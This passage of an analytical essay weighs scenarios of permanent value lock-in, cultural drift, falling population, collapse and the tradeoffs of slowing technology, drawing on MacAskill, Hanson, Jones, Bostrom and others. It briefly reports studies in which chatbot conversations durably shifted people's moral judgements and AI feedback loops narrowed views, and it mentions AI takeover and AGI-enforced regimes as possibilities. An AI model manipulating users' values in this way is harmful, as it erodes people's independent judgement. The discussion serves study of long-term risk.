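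Very long lives would remove another obstacle to lasting stasis. MacAskill imagines Stalin making a digital copy of himself and filling the Politburo, police and army with more copies. A long-lived ruler could still have a change of heart, as the Indian emperor Ashoka is said to have done after a bloody conquest. But MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, so a zealot could ensure that no evidence would ever change his faith.

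People might also design their successors. A dictator whose subjects were designed to be loyal would not need to watch them. MacAskill thinks such design could stop values from changing even without a dictator. He cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older generations die and newer ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If parents and companies could choose the next generation's convictions, many would choose their own. This seems the most plausible of his mechanisms, because it requires no conspiracy. It would probably preserve a variety of creeds, though, since the designers would disagree with one another.

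Concentrated power would remove competition between states, and the ruler would never have to hear a good argument against his views. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

The last mechanism is easy defence: if holding territory became far easier than taking it, whoever held power at that moment could keep it indefinitely. He thinks other stars may be this easy to defend, and calculates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Easy defence would protect free societies as well as closed ones, but nobody could liberate the closed ones, and a dissenter several light years from the nearest free society would find it much harder to escape into exile than Bayle did.

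A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, objected that undying institutions with different values would keep competing, so natural selection would keep changing the mix of values. The objection is weaker if territory is easy to defend, but it still has some force, because rulers who could not conquer each other might grow at different rates while unclaimed territory remained.

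### From ten years to for ever

A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure it for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure it for forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

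Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of failing in its first decade. The outcome depends on what happens to the risk afterwards:

| Risk of failure | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years | Lasts a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 0.003% | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| 10% in each stage, with each stage twice as long as the last | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| As above, but the risk per stage also halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

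The first row describes an ordinary stable dictatorship. In the second row, the annual risk halves with every stage, which is enough for a very long reign but not an endless one. A permanent regime requires something like the third row, where the annual risk shrinks faster than the stages lengthen.

### Whether the past is a guide

Historical states allow a rough test, because a regime heading for permanence should get safer as it ages. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied the lifespans of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they covered 324 states over five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. States fared better with age than people do, whose risk of dying doubles every six or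 seven years, and a few states lasted for millennia. But on average, old states were no safer than middle-aged ones, which is much closer to the first row of the table than to the others.

Even an empire without rivals might not last. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a simulation of farming empires in which elites multiply until there are too few good positions for them, and the state breaks apart. Rivals annexed most of the simulated states, but the largest empires all fell to internal crisis. The simulation is built on the assumption that all farming states are prone to this problem, so it illustrates how an unrivalled empire can fail but is weak evidence that all of them must.

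A state's survival or collapse is also a poor measure of whether its values last. In GPS Daily's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that the societies that came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process". In China, by contrast, dynasties fell repeatedly, but the Confucian classics remained central to officials' education until the government abolished the old civil service examinations in 1905.

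MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably although the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can stop. He also argues that it is beginning to look possible to remove the known causes of flux, such as death and conquest. He is right that the fates of states run by mortal kings are weak evidence about a state run by machines. But for the same reason, history provides almost no evidence that such a state would last, so his argument has to rest on reasoning about technology that does not exist yet.

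Some people who find that reasoning persuasive are uneasy about it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, and notes that Hanson's blog criticised him on the point.

### A third of the uncertainty

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, will fall by about a third this century. That would be the case if there were a one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century and a two-in-three chance that nothing is, but he expects many events that each settle a little. An observer in 2100 would still be quite uncertain, since a fall of a third in the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 18%.

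He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. That would mean that things such as which countries lead and what institutions they create will settle more than a sixth of all the uncertainty about the long-run future this century. He offers no calculation for the figure, which relies heavily on AGI arriving soon. For that, he cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045.

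MacAskill also argues that extinction is less final than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that it stays empty is at most about a quarter. If the replacements were as good as humans, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears, so lock-in would matter more by comparison. These numbers are extremely speculative, and a bad lock-in could also be followed by something better if aliens arrived and defeated the locked-in regime.

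### Lock-in by feedback

Several recent studies look at a milder possibility, that everyday use of AI could make people's views converge and harden without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write. People then learn from the chatbots, and their new writing trains later versions.

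They model a group of *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence. The AI pools everyone's opinions and reports the result, and people treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own opinion coming back to them. If the AI gives each person's view a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight *λ*₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own view, the group settles permanently on a false answer when

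(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

Above that threshold, the confidence that comes from counting the same opinions twice grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early mistakes outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction exceed the threshold. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues also accept that people tend to trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows.

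They also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four topics the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people and the authority were all copies of one small language model, and such copies probably agree with each other more readily than real people would.

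Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence is mixed, and they call it preliminary. It comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The concepts people mention to a chatbot also depend on what they use it for, so a narrower range does not necessarily mean that their beliefs converged.

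Influence on individuals is better established. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and the shift was still there 14 days later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a slower effect, the "trust trap". An assistant that has learned someone's past preferences earns their trust, so they rely on it more, and it then holds them to preferences they might otherwise have outgrown. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that researchers have not yet studied the complete loop, in which people influenced by AI produce the data that trains the next AI. It also notes that a loss of variety is not inevitable.

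Two weeks is far from a permanent freeze, but these studies are still relevant to Deutsch's argument because they suggest how a society might end up with fewer new ideas without coercion.

### Whether protecting open inquiry is itself a lock-in

If a government took these warnings seriously and set up an AGI to protect open inquiry forever, that would also be a lock-in by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because it would rule out every future in which people gave up free discussion. MacAskill warns that even a commitment to a few minimal moral norms could lead step by step to a much fuller one.

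The usual defence is that locking in a conclusion differs from locking in people's freedom to revise it. The United States Constitution did both. In 1787 it stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. The First Amendment, ratified in 1791, protected speech, the press and the right to petition. The slave-trade clause protected a terrible trade for twenty years, while these freedoms helped people attack slavery itself. From 1836 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, and former president John Quincy Adams campaigned against the rule until the House dropped it in 1844. Southern states meanwhile suppressed abolitionist writing, because slaveholders understood that free discussion threatened slavery.

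An open society can vote to close itself, but one that closes itself with the technology MacAskill describes might never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of closing for good, its chance of still being open after 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 100,000 years it would be about 0.004%. Anyone who wants open inquiry to last that long therefore needs to make closing a society harder than winning an ordinary majority vote. Mill similarly thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give it up.

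The distinction is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as inquiry. MacAskill compares restarting the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution. In 1798, seven years after the First Amendment, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. Madison attacked the law as unconstitutional and Hamilton came to support it, so their ghosts would have given opposite answers. An AGI that enforced either answer for ever would be locking in a conclusion, even if it was meant to protect freedom.

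West Germany managed this better. Its 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, and its constitutional court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Those bans restricted political debate, and people still argue whether the second was necessary. But the details remained open to change, and from 1968 a new communist party could operate legally.

A permanent rule would probably do least harm if it forbade only irreversible steps, such as creating citizens who are incapable of disagreeing. Later generations could then set the exact limits of free speech themselves, perhaps through laws that expire unless renewed, and could argue openly against the permanent rule. If Deutsch is right, the rule would also have to cover how people raise or design the next generation, because a right to dissent is useless to people who cannot think of an alternative.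 That would make it far more intrusive than a ban on censorship. There would still be a risk that open inquiry itself turns out to be a mistake that nobody can correct, but it is a small risk to accept because people would need open inquiry to discover the mistake.

### How a collapse could end in lock-in

People who fear collapse and people who fear stasis may be worried about two stages of the same disaster. Both routes that Denkenberger named in reply to OscarD begin with a collapse and end in stasis, so good values might be lost for ever even if they would normally have recovered.

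A weakened world could fall to a single regime. In 1945 much of Europe and East Asia was in ruins, and until 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the threat of war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. The American government did not try it, but another victor might have. After a modern collapse, the gap in power between one surviving industrial state and everyone else could be far wider than it was in 1945. A very deep collapse might leave nobody with enough ships, fuel and communications to govern the world, so the danger is probably greatest when a disaster ruins most powers and leaves one largely intact.

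The second is that survivors could build AGI while their values were at their worst. How much damage this would make permanent depends on timing. Suppose the harm to values halves every 50 years, roughly two generations, and survivors build AGI *T* years after the disaster. The share of the harm that remains to be locked in is then

2^(−*T*/50)

The share is 71% if AGI arrives after 25 years, 25% if it arrives after 100 years, and under 2% if it arrives after 300 years. By this route, a disaster that barely interrupted AI research could do more lasting harm than one that destroyed computer chip factories, even if it killed far fewer people. A period of troubles might be especially dangerous, because governments at war have strong reasons to keep funding the research.

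The calculation assumes that values recover steadily. They may instead stay bad until some unpredictable event improves them. If the wait were as long as it was in Greece after its palaces fell, even a delay of 300 years would leave most of the harm in place.

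## Slow decline through falling population and cultural drift

Open inquiry could also disappear without a disaster or a dictator. Robin Hanson expects today's rich societies to shrink over several centuries until groups with quite different values replace them. He set out the whole argument to Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview for the newsletter that also published *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. It runs as follows:

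1. Cultures have become fewer and safer from competition, while technology and norms have come to change much faster.
2. Norms therefore drift into forms that make a society less likely to last.
3. The clearest result is low fertility, so world population will peak and then fall.
4. A shrinking economy will produce almost no innovation.
5. Insular groups with many children will keep growing until they dominate. His examples are the Amish, Christian communities in North America that limit their use of modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews.
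6. These groups do not value open inquiry, and a world without innovation will have little practical reason to keep it.

Hanson does not expect extinction, and compares the outcome to the fall of Rome. Some of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. For instance, insular groups could inherit the world even if innovation never slowed.

### Why norms might go wrong

Hanson pictures each culture as a point on a map of possible ways of life. Cultures can thrive in only one region of the map. That region moves as technology changes, and the cultures also drift. Some cultures will stay inside the region if there are many of them, if those outside soon die out, and if neither the region nor the cultures move fast.

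By his account, the peasant villages of 1700 met these conditions, but today's rich world culture meets none of them. The world economy once doubled about every thousand years and now doubles about every twenty. Governments merged the villages into one or two hundred nations, whose elites now share most of the norms that matter. From about 1900, many of those elites, and later youth movements, also tried to change culture, usually without asking whether the changes would help their society last.

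He worries about norms that a whole society must share, such as when to marry or what the law lets people sell, but not about food, music or business methods, which people can vary on their own. Iran is the only country with a legal market in kidneys, so other countries have only one trial to learn from.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson argued that industries improve mostly because better firms replace worse ones. Chief executives can sack almost anyone and stand to make fortunes, yet they usually fail to repair a decaying company culture. Rutt, who has led two such rescues, guessed that about a third succeed. National leaders have less power and weaker incentives, so Hanson expects them to do worse.

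The comparison is fair for deliberate repair, but cultures also copy each other. Most countries abolished slavery and adopted vaccination without any culture dying. Hanson accepts that copying happens but thinks people copy whatever practices have prestige, and those may not be the ones that last.

Falling fertility is Hanson's best evidence that cultural drift does harm, but it fits his theory imperfectly. Aimless drift should push norms in different directions, yet he counts about half a dozen trends that all reduce births, including later parenthood and more demanding standards of child-rearing. He could answer that a single world culture drifts in a single direction. But births in rural France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before, by his own account, the French state drew its peasants into a national culture. That looks more like a response to new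 conditions than like drift. The rest of his argument depends only on fertility staying low, whatever the cause.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Growth theory links population to innovation. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) starts from the fact that women in rich countries have about 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. In standard models, people discover ideas, which everyone can then use. If the population shrinks, so does the flow of new ideas.

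In the simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Suppose it grows at rate *g* today and the population falls at a constant rate *n*. After *t* years knowledge will be growing at

*g* × e^(−*nt*)

All future growth adds up to *g*/*n*, so knowledge can never exceed exp(*g*/*n*) times its present level. If knowledge now grows at *g* = 2% a year and population shrinks at *n* = 1% a year, the cap is e², or about 7.4 times, and the growth rate halves every 69 years. Jones's example uses 1% for both rates, which gives a cap of about 2.7 times.

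The simple version assumes that ideas stay as easy to find as they are now. Jones also gives a version in which they get harder to find, as research on particular industries suggests, and the cap is then far lower. His own example is in the top row, and the other rows apply his formulas to different rates:

| Growth today | Population decline | Cap if ideas stay as easy to find | Cap if ideas get harder to find |
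|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 times | 1.6–1.9 times |
| 2% | 1% | 7.4 times | 1.9–2.5 times |
| 2% | 0.5% | 55 times | 2.4–3.4 times |

In this model, income per person levels off above today's while the population dwindles. Jones notes that living standards would fall if knowledge also decayed, as it has when some civilisations declined. Hanson's picture of decline therefore needs a further mechanism, which he gives in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. Many products are profitable only at large scale, so a shrinking economy would have to give up some of its efficient methods.

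Jones also found that a policy response can come too late. In his calibration, once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even a policy that fully accounts for the ideas future children would produce can no longer restore growth, because new people would add too little to the existing stock of knowledge. But he warns that "the results in this paper are not a forecast", and names AI, much lower mortality and the spread of high-fertility groups as ways out.

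Hanson does forecast. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause* he supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every *D* years until population peaks, and then halves every *H* years for ever. From the peak onwards, it will produce as much in total as a growing economy would have produced in

*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years

Hanson takes *D* as about 24 and assumes the peak is 30 years away. If women then have 1.48 children each, *H* is 60, and the world can expect about as much further innovation as 73 years at the recent pace would bring. With 1.05 children the figure is 58 years, and with 1.68 it is 92. A reader of his earlier post objected that a smaller economy would innovate more slowly but would not stop. By "halt" Hanson means that each year's discoveries would be an ever smaller fraction of everything already discovered, which agrees with Jones.

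These calculations extend present trends a long way. UN projections put the peak in the 2080s, later than Hanson does, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* doubts that anyone can reliably project another century or two beyond that. In the 1930s, many demographers expected the populations of Britain and the United States to shrink, shortly before the baby boom. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) lists other possible paths, including a decline that levels off and a cycle in which life gets worse, people give up less by having children, and births recover. The paper expects the decline to continue, however. Few countries have climbed back above replacement after falling well below it, though Kazakhstan went from about 1.8 children per woman in 1999 to more than three by 2021.

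The cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson doubt that innovation depends so heavily on population size. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Boyd accepts that population mattered when villagers improved their tools informally, the setting of Henrich's collective brain. But he says the institutions of modern research make it much less sensitive to population. Richerson adds that an engineering degree exposes a student to far more technical knowledge than anyone would pick up informally. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but thinks ten billion is plenty.

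Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson is right that diminishing returns to population, which Boyd mentions, don't rescue growth, because Jones's harder version already includes them. Boyd's point about institutions is stronger. About one person in a thousand is a researcher today, compared with about eight in a thousand in South Korea. If the whole world matched South Korea, population could fall by more than four-fifths before there were fewer researchers than now. At 1% a year, that would take nearly two centuries. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* points to another source of researchers, the talented people whom poverty in China and India, and barriers against women, have kept out of research. Hanson answers that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. Even so, sources this large could delay the slowdown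 well beyond Hanson's dates, though they could not prevent it for ever.

### When machines do research

Hanson allows that cheap enough human-level AI would let the economy keep growing as machines replaced the missing people, but he thought achieving this before the decline would be "quite a challenge". Progress since then has weakened that doubt. By late 2026 AI was already doing a good deal of research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Machines cannot yet replace researchers entirely. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that models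 reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. But AI has decades to improve before even Hanson's early date for peak population.

If Jones's simple model is changed so that AI does the work of *M* researchers, growth depends on the number of people plus *M*, so it no longer tends to zero as the people disappear. If AI supplied only a quarter as much research effort as humanity does today, and never improved, growth would settle at a quarter of today's rate, or 0.5% a year if it is now 2%, and there would be no cap. If ideas get harder to find, a fixed *M* would give ever slower growth, but still no cap. *past and future of economic growth paper*, a summary of another paper by Jones, reports that enough automation of research could instead make growth accelerate without limit.

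The claim that fewer people will produce less innovation is now the weakest step in Hanson's argument. It could still be true if the economy shrank so early or so much that nobody could keep building chips and power stations.

AI research does not weaken his claim about norms. It produces better medicines, software and theorems, and he already thinks that kind of innovation works well, but it does not create independent cultures or weed out harmful norms. Greater wealth would protect societies from the consequences of their mistakes for longer, and faster technological change would give norms less time to adapt. If billions of people also took advice from the same few models, cultures might become even more alike.

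### Whether the Amish would inherit the world

The Amish population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, according to *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth*, doubling roughly every 16 years. Figures that the blog Isegoria reposted in *The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022) show an increase from 177,910 in 2000 to 373,620 in 2022, a doubling every 20 or 21 years. At the slower pace, 400,000 Amish would become ten billion in about 300 years.

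Hanson's precedent for the growth of the Amish and Haredim is the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. But Christians grew largely by making converts, and the Amish and Haredim seek few. French Canadians are a closer parallel. Their numbers doubled every 25 to 30 years in the century after 1760, mostly through births, and Catholic priests encouraged large families. Quebec women still had about four children each in the late 1950s, but fewer than two by the early 1970s.

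Children also leave. Suppose women in an insular group have *F* children each and a share *s* of them stay. The group grows by a factor of *Fs*/2 each generation, leaving aside early deaths. If those who leave have *f* children each, as the rest of society does, then in the long run the share of people living outside the group settles at

*F*(1 − *s*) / (*F* − *f*)

With *f* = 1.5 and generations of 27 years, some possible outcomes are:

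| Children per woman in the group | Share who stay | Years to grow from 400,000 to 10 billion | Long-run share of people outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 290 | 20% |
| 5 | 85% | 360 | 21% |
| 5 | 60% | 670 | 57% |
| 4 | 75% | 670 | 40% |

The Amish today are close to the cases in the first two rows. Their population would stop growing only if about two-thirds of their children left, so departures alone won't stop that growth. But departures would keep adding people to the rest of society.

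Ivan put a similar point to Hanson. Many of his friends in San Francisco and New York have low fertility themselves but come from large families one or two generations back, and he sees no reason why that flow of people should ever stop. Hanson replied that people leave insular groups because a large, rich civilisation attracts them, and that once it has shrunk, those who leave will only form milder versions of the group they came from.

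On the assumptions in the first row, however, the larger society would not disappear. Starting from ten billion, it would fall to about 1.2 billion after two centuries, more people than were alive in 1800, and then grow again as more people joined it. If its women had only one child each, it would fall to about 140 million, and Hanson's reply would be more convincing.

The heirs might also differ from today's Amish. Pacifists who governed a continent would need someone to defend it, and Hanson himself expects successful groups to grow rich, trade widely, merge into a new monoculture and decline in turn. The customs they kept would depend on what makes them fertile now. Kevin Drum's blog post *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes their fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that explanation is right, equality between the sexes would be at risk along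 with open inquiry.

### Whether anyone would keep truth-seeking

Hanson thinks liberal norms spread because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared falling behind. That motive disappears when there are no more innovations to make. He also thinks open inquiry gained its prestige from the successes of early science and industry, and that schools then passed on its habits. The next civilisation to rise need not repeat this history, and might teach its children that free questioning was one of the mistakes that ruined ours.

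*Considerations on Cultural Drift* objects that truth-seeking is surely useful enough to survive. Hanson replies that if the sea had no fish for centuries, nobody would keep up the skill of catching them, however valuable it would be when the fish returned. This analogy works for the search for new technology but less well for open inquiry in general, which also exposes corrupt officials and bad medicine, even when nothing new is being invented. But the people it exposes often decide whether to allow it, so its usefulness has never protected it much.

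Rulers might also lose this motive if machines did most of the innovating, since a state that no longer needed free-thinking scientists to keep up with its rivals would have less reason to tolerate them. The motive already looks weak, given that V-Dem has recorded falling freedom of expression in dozens of countries during a period of rapid technical progress.

Communities that preserve learning would be a much cheaper remedy than reforming world culture, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests building the equivalent of monasteries. Modern storage makes copying almost free, but Hanson points out that the Romans' successors lost knowledge for reasons other than the cost of storage. Some techniques worked only at a large scale, and some books offended the new religion. He imagines a foundation that scatters memory sticks full of music and books around the world. The new dominant culture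 would warn its children that these objects were satanic and hunt them down. He would therefore add tools that help the finders prosper, giving them a reason to protect the rest.

A community devoted to questioning everything would not share the faith of an Amish majority. Jews in Christian Europe are therefore a more relevant example than the monks who copied pagan authors, because the monks shared their neighbours' faith. Strong communities and a duty to teach their sons to read helped Jews keep their learning for more than a thousand years among neighbours who often persecuted them.

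### Defending a culture with the selection that may remove it

The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. Its writer reasons that if less liberal cultures have more children and replace ours, selection is working as it should, and that the losses Hanson regrets, such as liberality, matter to people who already hold our values. Hanson replied in the comments that this was his concern. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement, and that he takes the outside view to make people see the threat.

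Restoring the variety and harsh selection that he thinks kept cultures healthy might save civilisation but remove open inquiry, the part of it he values most. The villages of 1700 had those conditions, and hardly any of them tolerated open inquiry. One idea on his list is to let capitalism run more of life, including for-profit orphanages that could sell the children they raised when they turned 18. He says this is not his favoured solution, but it shows that adaptive pressure could undo even the abolition of slavery. He also doubts that capitalism would do much for abstract inquiry.

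In *Cultural Rationality*, Hanson's usual advice is that people choose the few features they love most and combine them with others that help a culture last. He even suggests that people like him might try to believe in the Judeo-Christian God, since the likely winners do. In October 2026, he called on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

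Having many different ways of life suits open inquiry, and Mill wanted people to experiment with them. This variety can exist with less harsh selection, because criticism can eliminate some bad norms without the people who hold them dying out. Hanson doubts that people can spot harmful norms in time, or change them once they do. South Korea offers some support for his view, since it has spent heavily to raise its birth rate and still has one of the lowest in the world.

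The *retrospective* describes his proposal for new subcultures that keep most modern values but have many children and stay apart from the mainstream. Staying apart, however, usually means limiting what children learn. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about age 14. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from the faith. A community that taught its children to question everything would surely lose more of them. Even so, if its women had four children each, it would not shrink until more than half of those children left.

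## How to weigh development, slowdown and collapse

Hanson fears that innovation will stop, while many people who worry about catastrophes think it may not stop soon enough. Slowing technological development could reduce the risk that new technology causes a collapse or makes a permanent dictatorship possible, but it would also leave the world exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear weapons.

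### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one partly by luck. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few groups other than states can make. If physics had allowed anyone to build one at home from metal and glass, no city would have been safe. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known in advance whether it would.

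He defines destruction as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A black ball could therefore cause a collapse without extinction.

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is neither realistic nor desirable. He would rather delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, but he doubts this would be enough against a weapon that anyone could make. Preventing every attempt to use one would take extremely thorough policing, and restraining states would take effective global government. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that streams sound and video to monitoring centres. He recognises that a tyrant could misuse this system, and it is close to what people who fear stasis dread most. Protecting a vulnerable world could therefore raise the chance of lock-in.

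### Why stopping can be dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe, which they define as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They start from the premise that some dangers come from existing technology. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however small the risk. A long future is possible only if the period of danger is temporary, in which case it helps to get through it quickly.

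Suppose humanity could cross the dangerous period in one century at a 20% risk, giving it an 80% chance of surviving. If it took five centuries instead, at a 10% risk in each, its chance would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The slower route would be safer only if it cut the risk per century below about 4.4%.

The same reasoning counts against collapse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnology of the past century again. The parameters of their main simulation, which begins in about 1949, imply a risk of about 4% over its first 75 years, so each replay would reduce the expected value of the future by roughly that much.

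They also explain why the danger might be temporary. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the outcome depends on *γ*, a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is above 1, as many estimates suggest, the best policy eventually pushes the yearly risk down towards zero. If *γ* is 1 or less, a catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy.

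With *γ* = 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A ten-year leap forward in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap also created a one-off risk of just over 1%, that risk would cancel the gain.

### When slowing down wins

A model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) helps to show what slowing down has to achieve. In each period, humanity has some chance *e* of leaving the dangerous era. If it stays, it faces a chance *d* of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If neither chance changes over time, its probability of eventually leaving safely is

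*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

For a few made-up values:

| Policy | Chance of leaving, per century | Chance of catastrophe, per century | Chance of eventually leaving safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 20% | 10% | 71% |
| Half the progress, same danger | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Half the progress, half the danger | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| Half the progress, a fifth of the danger | 10% | 2% | 85% |
| Permanent halt | 0% | 2% | 0% |

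Slowing down therefore helps when it reduces the danger by a larger proportion than it reduces progress towards safety. This could happen in several ways.

One possibility is that speed itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having a technology from the risk of introducing it. They call the second transition risk, and it resembles drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. If each new technology carries the same risk however fast the next one follows, speed makes no difference, because people will eventually draw every ball. But if the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power *ζ*, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ* and halves the time taken. The total risk is then multiplied by 2^(*ζ* − 1), which is an increase whenever *ζ* is above 1. With *ζ* = 1.5, the total risk would be about 41% higher.

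Existing dangers limit how far this argument goes. In a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest rate of growth may be limited when speed is dangerous, but stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. They add that this rate "may easily be high".

Safety might also improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Treaties, habits of cooperation and moral understanding may take generations to develop, and faster economic growth would not necessarily speed them up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own main result in which danger grows with the level of technology while protection improves with the passage of time. In this example, the chance of survival is 37% if technology stands still, 14% if it grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows in proportion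 to time or faster.

The paper's more hopeful results also depend on wise policy. The forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that an earlier version treated safety as a single decision made by the whole world. A country with 4% of the world's people gets only about 4% of the benefit when it pays to make the world safer, so even a rich country may pay too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. Aschenbrenner had warned in an early draft that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the economy and research becomes much less productive.

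A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises another case, in which risk is low now but a very high peak lies ahead. Suppose crossing the peak carries a 50% risk and staying put carries a 0.1% risk per century. The total risk of staying put would take about 69,000 years to reach 50%. Staying put would be worse in the very long run, but people would have plenty of time to find a safer way across.

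Delaying one technology differs from delaying all of them. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligent AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, but also leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers that such an AI might reduce. Delay helps if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined. For example, if a century's delay cut AI risk from 20% to 10%, it would be worthwhile as long as the other risks added less than about 11% over that century.

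The risks of a slowdown depend partly on how it is achieved. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that the leaders of the United States and China would both prefer to avoid an economy that doubles every six months, because it would threaten their own positions. But each country has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to. One solution is to give a single country or international project a long enough lead to go slowly. MacAskill warns that this could leave one extremely powerful organisation in charge, so he wants power divided within the leading country or among several democracies. A slowdown that required a world monopoly could reduce the chance of collapse but raise the chance of permanent stasis.

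### How much danger growth is worth

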